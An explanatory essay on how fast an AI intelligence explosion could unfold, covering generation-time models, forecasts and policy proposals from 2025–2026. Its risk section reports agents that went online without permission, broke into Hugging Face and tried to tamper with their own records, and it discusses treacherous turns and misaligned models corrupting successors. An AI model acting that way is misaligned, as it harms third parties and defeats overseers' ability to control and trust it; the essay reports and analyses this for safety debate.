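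If AI writes four-fifths of the code and people produce several times as much as before, the results should be visible outside the companies' own accounts. The companies also have an interest in reporting such gains. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who found "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. The clearest public acceleration began before AI agents did much research, and the recent increase across all developers is only 1.4-fold.

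Part of the answer is that capability scores reflect a research advance only after a developer has put it into a finished model, and a large training run alone can take three months. Most of the growth in AI labour happened after March 2026, when AI was completing just 1% of Anthropic's research work under light supervision. That growth would barely have affected the models that existed when Naam wrote.

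A steady trend is also weaker evidence against AI's contribution than it seems, because ideas get harder to find and a good deal of help from AI may already be keeping progress steady. This argument could explain away any trend, but it does lead to a testable prediction. Models released in 2027 will be the first that agents helped to develop from start to finish. If AI labour matters as much as METR thinks, those models should improve faster than the 2026 models, both at Anthropic and at other companies.

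## How fast could an explosion be, and when might it start?

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. An explosion would need several more such doublings, and how soon they could come depends partly on how long each round of AI development takes, which Jones's equation leaves out. The equation treats research as continuous, with every small improvement immediately helping to produce the next. Real AI development goes in steps, because a company has to find a better method, train a model with it and put the model to work before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

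### Why the steps have to get shorter

In Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite even though each step only doubles it.

If each doubling takes at least three months because chips take time to manufacture, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but after that the speed doubles every three months. At the four-year mark, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After ten years their speed is finite but implausibly high, at more than 500 million times the starting speed.

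Ord turns this into a theorem. Let $T_n$ be the time that the *n*th trip around the loop takes, and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds to the AI's ability. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The trips must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the improvements must add up without limit. Infinitely many trips are needed because a finite number, each adding a finite amount, would give only a finite total by any given date.

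Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other. If the trips take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so ability stays finite at every date, even if every trip multiplies it by a larger factor than the last. But if each trip takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into ten times the length of the first, and a small fixed gain per trip is enough for ability to become infinite in that time.

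Infinite ability is therefore much harder to reach than Jones's equation suggests, but very fast growth is not. If the generation time stayed fixed at three months, ability could double in the first generation, quadruple in the second, rise eightfold in the third, and so on. After two years it would be about 69 billion times the starting level. Growth of this kind eventually overtakes every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and Ord considers it the default form of super-exponential growth once the steps are taken into account.

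He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the generation time to nothing. An AI agent can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but those are a small part of the system and soon stop yielding gains. Better pretraining takes months. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. If each trip improves the AI by a roughly constant percentage, he expects an explosion to go like this:

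1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but far faster than before.
4. The AI approaches some upper limit and levels off.

An example with invented numbers shows how different the first and third phases could be. Suppose each trip makes AI 20% more efficient, the first trip takes three months, and each later trip is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of a week. At the initial pace, efficiency would double in about a year. Trips would reach their minimum length after about 28 months, and efficiency would then rise about 13,000-fold a year until something else limited it.

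The rise in the second phase could easily look like the beginning of a hyperbola. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under older models, that curve would appear to be heading for infinity, but if the pattern continues, the measure grows only as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with *t* in months, which is finite on every date. He concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from growth rates over a limited period without assuming a particular equation.

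### Three-month training runs

For software, the time it takes to train a model may set the minimum length of each round of improvement. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the time to train a leading model at about three months. A developer can shorten this by accepting a smaller improvement in the model. If training becomes twice as efficient, for example, they can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

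Forethought's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. If the developer uses a sixth doubling to halve the training run, the whole loop goes twice as fast. Retraining therefore delays the acceleration by about 20%. This estimate assumes that training runs shrink gradually as AI takes over the research, and that a developer can spread training over enough chips to finish early.

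The delay is much longer if AI takes over suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought also modelled this case, starting from a point where software doubles roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs take 30 days at first | Runs take 100 days at first |
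|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Chan and colleagues' exponents imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software, which is between the second and third rows. With 100-day runs, the explosion takes between 10 and 16 months. If Ord is right about a minimum generation time, the last stretch of each curve wouldn't happen, but the figures still show roughly how long the steep part could last.

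Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have become much shorter by then or developers can improve models a great deal without retraining. The second exception is a large one, because developers can improve a finished model through post-training, better tools and cheaper inference, and the speedup of 2024 seems to have come mostly from post-training. Ten months is a reasonable guess, but it isn't a physical minimum.

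### How much progress in one year?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of a software explosion in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from when AI can do all AI research, and measure progress in years at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and compute. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

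Their simulations vary three main inputs. The first is how many times faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research, with a central value of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. The second is *r*, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume no growth in compute, so more chips would add to the progress they simulate.

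A lot of the 60% comes from the initial jump and not from any feedback afterwards. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to software. If software accounts for the same share of progress as a whole, and improves eight times as fast as before, one year brings

$$8 \times 0.46 \approx 3.7$$

years of progress, even if the pace never rises again. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve almost 22 times as fast as before, averaged over the year. That takes a huge initial jump, strong feedback or both.

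The initial jump is also the hardest input to defend. METR estimates that AI multiplies the pace at Anthropic by about 1.7 today, and nobody has seen the effect of AI doing all the work. If Trammell is right that large numbers of AI researchers can't work together efficiently at first, or if experimental compute runs short, the jump could be closer to 2 than to 8. The 60% and 20% figures are best read as careful guesses by people who think the feedback loop is real.

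### Chips, factories and robots

AI could also speed up the supply of hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two slower feedback loops to the software one. In the first, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). In the second, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories. The paper gives its estimates in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

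| What AI has automated | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Increase in effective compute before limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip research as well | Many months to produce the new chips | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production as well | Years to build a factory | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because hardware research has had higher returns than software research, and because robots can build more robots without any new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many more. The more certain loops are also slower. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled about every 12 months. At that rate, it would take a year to make as many new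 chips as already exist.

If software alone isn't enough to cause an explosion, one could still follow, but less suddenly. It would also involve many more companies and countries, which would be able to see it coming.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the physical loop could run. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for calculating the maximum growth rate of an economy that can produce all of its own inputs. The method is normally of little use for real economies, because industry can't manufacture workers. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, including operating robots, so industry can manufacture workers too. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, physical output then doubles roughly every year, or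 in well under two years once construction delays are included.

This is so much faster than today's growth mainly because more output would be reinvested. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building a second factory is pointless if nobody is available to work in it, but it would be very profitable if robots could do the work. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock would replace about $5,000 of labour a week at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

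But it would start slowly, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He thinks oil is the only resource that would run short. If one task in twenty still needed people, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people, since everyone else would be free to do that task. That seems too optimistic, because an accountant can't quickly learn to repair chip-making machines. But Binder's calculation doesn't depend on any estimate of *r*. Hanson's historical pattern suggested doublings every week or two, far faster than factories and power stations could manage in Binder's tables.

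The loops could also help each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that linked fields can explode together when none would alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% in software and 0.3% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.4% in software. Either field by itself would fade, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. If both start with a 1% improvement, though, the next round brings 1.2% in software and 0.9% in chips, and the round after that 1.32% and 0.9%. In the long run each round is about 6% bigger than the last. (The factor of 1.06 is the largest eigenvalue of the table formed by the four numbers.)

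The same holds for more fields, and extra money for research adds another link. An estimate of *r* below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. The added links strengthen the feedback, but rounds that pass through hardware take much longer, which partly offsets the gain.

### Sudden, fast or slow

People who agree that AI will transform the world disagree about how abruptly it will happen. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. On this view, once a system can redesign itself well enough, it no longer needs much from the outside world, so all other projects combined can't keep up.

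Hanson thinks this gives far too much weight to one feedback loop. He argues that "intelligence" is either a vague word for being good at thinking or the name of something specific, and that in the second case an intelligence explosion is "only one of thousands of possibilities". In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects the next great speedup to come when factories can make labour as they now make machines. Factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, but the supply of labour limits them. Growth would be explosive, but spread across an economy of firms that trade with one another. Binder's automated economy is a version of this that doubles more slowly.

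Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* takes a middle position, predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, people will see AI transform the economy before the fastest growth begins. People often call this scenario a "slow takeoff", although world output has never doubled in as little as four years.

A software explosion doesn't have to follow that order. If it took one to three years, as several of the estimates above suggest, it could be over before a four-year doubling was complete. AI would have improved in many continuous steps, as Christiano expects, but there would have been little warning in the economic data.

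The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the slowest forecast in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing AI methods from developing products, adopting those products and reorganising work around them, and each stage has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

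Binder replies that AI able to do any job would spread more like a supply of skilled workers than like cars or trains, and that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that using a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a company around it. Their argument is strong for hospitals and power grids, and so for the industrial loop, but much weaker for the software loop, where the companies that develop AI are also the customers. OpenAI went from occasional use of agents to having them run more hours than its staff in about half a year.

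So far, events have fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. AI became commercially useful long before it could do research alone, and several companies have advanced at a similar pace. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens after a system crosses a threshold that none has crossed yet, so gradual progress toward that threshold is only modest evidence against him.

### What the dated forecasts are about

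Forecasts of when "it" will happen often refer to different events, and their dates can differ by decades as a result. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060. But the 2023 date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. The 2023 survey is also old for this subject.

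The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave later dates in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. According to Longterm Wiki, they responded that the press had misrepresented them and that they had never been confident about 2027.

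The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team in the world without AI. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected this milestone in 2027.

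A panel that METR consulted in 2025 gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. In 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that there was a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
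| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Coding automation, then superintelligence | Both in 2027 |
| 2025 | METR's panel | Growth of effective compute triples | 8–20% by 2029 |
| January 2026 | *AI 2027*'s authors | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| 2026 | Clark | AI able to build its successor | 60% by end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
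| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The apparent swing from 2034 to 2027 arises partly because the dates are for different milestones, and a superhuman researcher would come before superintelligence. The November revision is still large, and it relies heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 times the old one at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end. AI would then multiply the pace by between 1.2 (1.3/1.06) and 2.1 (3/1.4). If the multiplier were only 1.2, much of the reason for the revision would disappear.

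Measured capabilities had also been behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The two comparisons can both be right, since AI could be helping researchers more than expected while the results take time to appear in finished models.

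The group is changing its forecasting method along with its dates. It used to extrapolate METR's time horizon, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers go from 1.5 times their unaided speed to twice it, the extra speed has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and the method projects further doublings until AI could replace the engineers. This speedup is closer to the quantity that matters, but estimates of it depend on self-reported gains, which have misled people before.

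The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (professional-standard forecasters) were among the furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's internal goal was an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. Multiplying that period by the same factor of one to three gives a date between March 2028 and early 2033, though a rule based on six-month forecasts may not hold over years.

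By 19 November 2026, Croxton (2026) had reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Arrival in 2027 would require both an early start and one of the faster explosions in Forethought's table. If a superhuman researcher arrived in the middle of 2027 and the explosion took 10 to 16 months, it would end between spring and autumn 2028. The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

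## Why might an intelligence explosion be catastrophic, and what has been proposed?

By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing to slow or limit AI development. Advanced AI would be dangerous even if it were developed slowly. People could use it to attack computer networks or design viruses, and it could be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers never intended. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to deal with these dangers and fewer people in a position to notice them.

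### What speed adds

Suppose a safety team needs three months to understand a fault in a model. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, it would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time, and the model might no longer be in use when the team finished. AI would speed up the safety team too, but Ord expects dangerous capabilities to speed up more, because decisions inside companies and society's response still depend on people. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

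People would also drop out of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Researchers already struggled to understand everything AI systems produced. If AI did most of the work, it would probably produce fewer results that people can follow, and competition would leave less time to check them. People who no longer do the research may eventually lose the skill to spot its flaws.

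An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gives some idea of what they might miss. The company had given about 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to take private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast is speculative, but the incident shows that agents can already cooperate against their operators' intentions, without an intelligence explosion.

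Once AI systems build their successors, a flaw can outlive the model it began in. A model might pass on bad habits through the training examples it writes, or reward its own mistakes when it grades a successor's answers. Ord also considers a deliberate version, in which a single misaligned AI corrupts all the later ones. If each handover from one model to the next has a 98% chance of preserving the developers' intentions, the chance that they survive ten handovers is

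$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

and after thirty it is about 55%. These numbers are only an illustration. Developers can go back to an earlier model if they find a fault, but an explosion would pack the handovers closer together and give them less time to find it.

Bigger jumps in capability between models would increase the risk. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people can learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do, but an explosion could skip those models. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds that good behaviour in a weak system may be little evidence that a stronger one will behave well. A misaligned AI that understands its position has a reason to cooperate while it is weak and stop cooperating once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn".

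### When a few months' lead is enough

If both sides were moving ten times as fast as they are now, a rival six months behind would lack the equivalent of five years of today's progress. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage", and he thought a fast takeoff would make one much more likely.

Five years of progress is a longer lead than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. The United States did not take over the world during that time, so even a very large lead isn't automatically decisive. But Chan and colleagues point out that fear of such a lead could be enough to start a war, because a rival might attack before the leader could use it.

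Even a perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous, because it could help a small group seize power. Governments and armies now need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. If AI did those people's jobs, a leader would need far less cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) therefore argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that solving alignment would not be enough to ensure a good outcome. They expect a century of technological progress in a few years to force many decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space. They add that people can't always leave these problems for a future superintelligence to solve.

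### Yudkowsky and Soares: only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers don't write an AI's goals but adjust billions of weights until the model behaves well in training, and that many different goals could produce that behaviour. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to keep humans alive, and it would need the energy and materials that humans depend on.

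Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work with superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill everyone who could learn from it. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they can't find out that way whether a method will still work on an AI that could escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

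The argument that there is only one try is hard to answer, and an explosion makes it stronger by leaving fewer systems to practise on. The book's claim that extinction is nearly certain is harder to defend. Developers can choose what a model learns from, inspect it and retrain it, none of which natural selection could do with people. Current models also seem to understand human values quite well, although that doesn't mean they care about them. Much of the disagreement is about how well safety methods will carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which nobody can test directly in advance.

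Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes nearly the opposite view, that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. He treats safety mostly as a matter of care and time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, does agree that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

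### Reasons for less alarm

AI might become superhuman in a few fields, likely including mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in general. This would give society more time, but it is only partly reassuring because hacking is one of the dangers and AI research could be another early field.

The physical world would also slow things down. Even a superintelligence might have to wait for experiments to finish, for suppliers to make unusual materials and for regulators to approve a product. Those delays offer much less protection against an AI that does damage through computers.

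AI can also speed up safety work. Anthropic's agents have already beaten human researchers on one safety problem. In cybersecurity, defenders could use AI to repair software about as quickly as attackers use it to find weaknesses, though many organisations are slow to install repairs. The plan to use AI for safety work is weakest where it is most needed, in checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, because a company would have to trust the AI systems doing the checking. Chan and colleagues consider that problem unsolved.

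Faster progress would also save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, every month of delay would lead to half a million more deaths.

Delaying AI would do serious harm, but the risk of going ahead without delay is also large. On these assumptions, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.7 points. These deaths are therefore a weak argument against a delay that makes AI substantially safer, though they are a good argument against one that achieves nothing.

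### What is in force

In early December 2026, most of the measures in force were voluntary, and Anthropic had adopted several of them alone.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| General transparency rules for leading AI companies | Law in California |
| Detailed reports on how far AI automates research | Voluntary and incomplete |
| Outside evaluators working inside a company | Under way at Anthropic, voluntary |
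| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic's commitment, as an experiment |
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run | In effect until January |
| Compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed |
| Law letting the US government block dangerous training or releases | Proposed |
| Shared capability limits based on perplexity | Proposed |
| International system for pacing AI research | Proposed |

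### Reports and inspectors

Because an explosion could begin out of public sight, Chan and colleagues want compulsory reports to cover the extent of automation, how research spending is divided, how fast algorithms are improving, and when AI makes important decisions. They say that existing rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a voluntary version, with figures on AI-led research, the oversight of agents, and the use of compute.

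The main objection is that more data might not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so each group could interpret the same data as consistent with its own view. Reports would still help detect a sudden change, and they cost little compared with the other proposals.

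A company could also report misleading numbers, so Amodei wants independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. American regulators already place inspectors at nuclear power plants and supervisors in large banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

However, evaluators can see a problem without being able to stop it. A company that gives them access voluntarily can also limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Amodei proposes letting the government block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

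### Waiting periods

Amodei's most specific proposal would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says could also be lengthened over time.

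A waiting period would make each round of the loop longer, as the late neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", but the comparison isn't quite right, because pulling out Fermi's rod raised the number of neutrons that each neutron led to. If every model had to wait 60 days before it could help build the next, the generation time could never fall below 60 days. By Ord's theorem, AI's ability could then never become infinite in a finite time, though it could still grow extremely fast.

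The delay is smaller than it sounds because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days per generation, provided that the wait is shorter than the time between models. With a 60-day wait, a model that speeds up research by 20% arrives only 10 days late in effect. One that doubles the pace costs 30 days. So the rule does most when the jumps are largest, which is when people would most need the time.

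*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the rule's total effect, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its numbers aren't an independent check.

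| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his own proposal would provide about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the only sensible response is to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

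A company might also avoid the rule by improving a model in many small steps, so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last. A regulator would need a good definition of a new model, and nobody has written one yet.

### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

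The two claims are compatible. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. The delay could still cost the company a good part of its lead. It may also be worth more than three days of extra time if Anthropic really does make its weights harder to steal. (OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.)

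Lifland wants to go much further. He thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing only American companies can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China was determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. But if Lifland is right about how long safety will take, Amodei's plan depends more on an agreement with China than his essays suggest.

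### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that the company should keep building smarter AI but that people must stay in charge of it.

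Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests comparing companies by their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to a limit on compute alone because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity alone made a poor limit. Perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning during post-training, so companies near a limit could put more effort into that stage and make their models far more capable without changing their perplexity scores.

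That is a serious weakness, but perplexity could still work as one of several limits, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. A more basic problem is that nobody has said where the limits should be or what safeguards would be adequate. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

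### Who would benefit from the rules?

No company wants to slow down alone. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Few countries would sign an agreement without being able to check that their rivals were keeping it, so the tools would include ways to do that. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the statement, warned that the plan works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

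Critics suspect that the companies have another motive. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford audits and lawyers that a new company can't, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would protect their lead.

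Some details of Amodei's November plan don't fit that explanation well. The waiting period applies only to frontier models, so it would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Companies that want regulation for their own benefit usually ask for the opposite. The charge would be more convincing if the final law required expensive audits of small developers, or if it let the leading companies choose their own inspectors.
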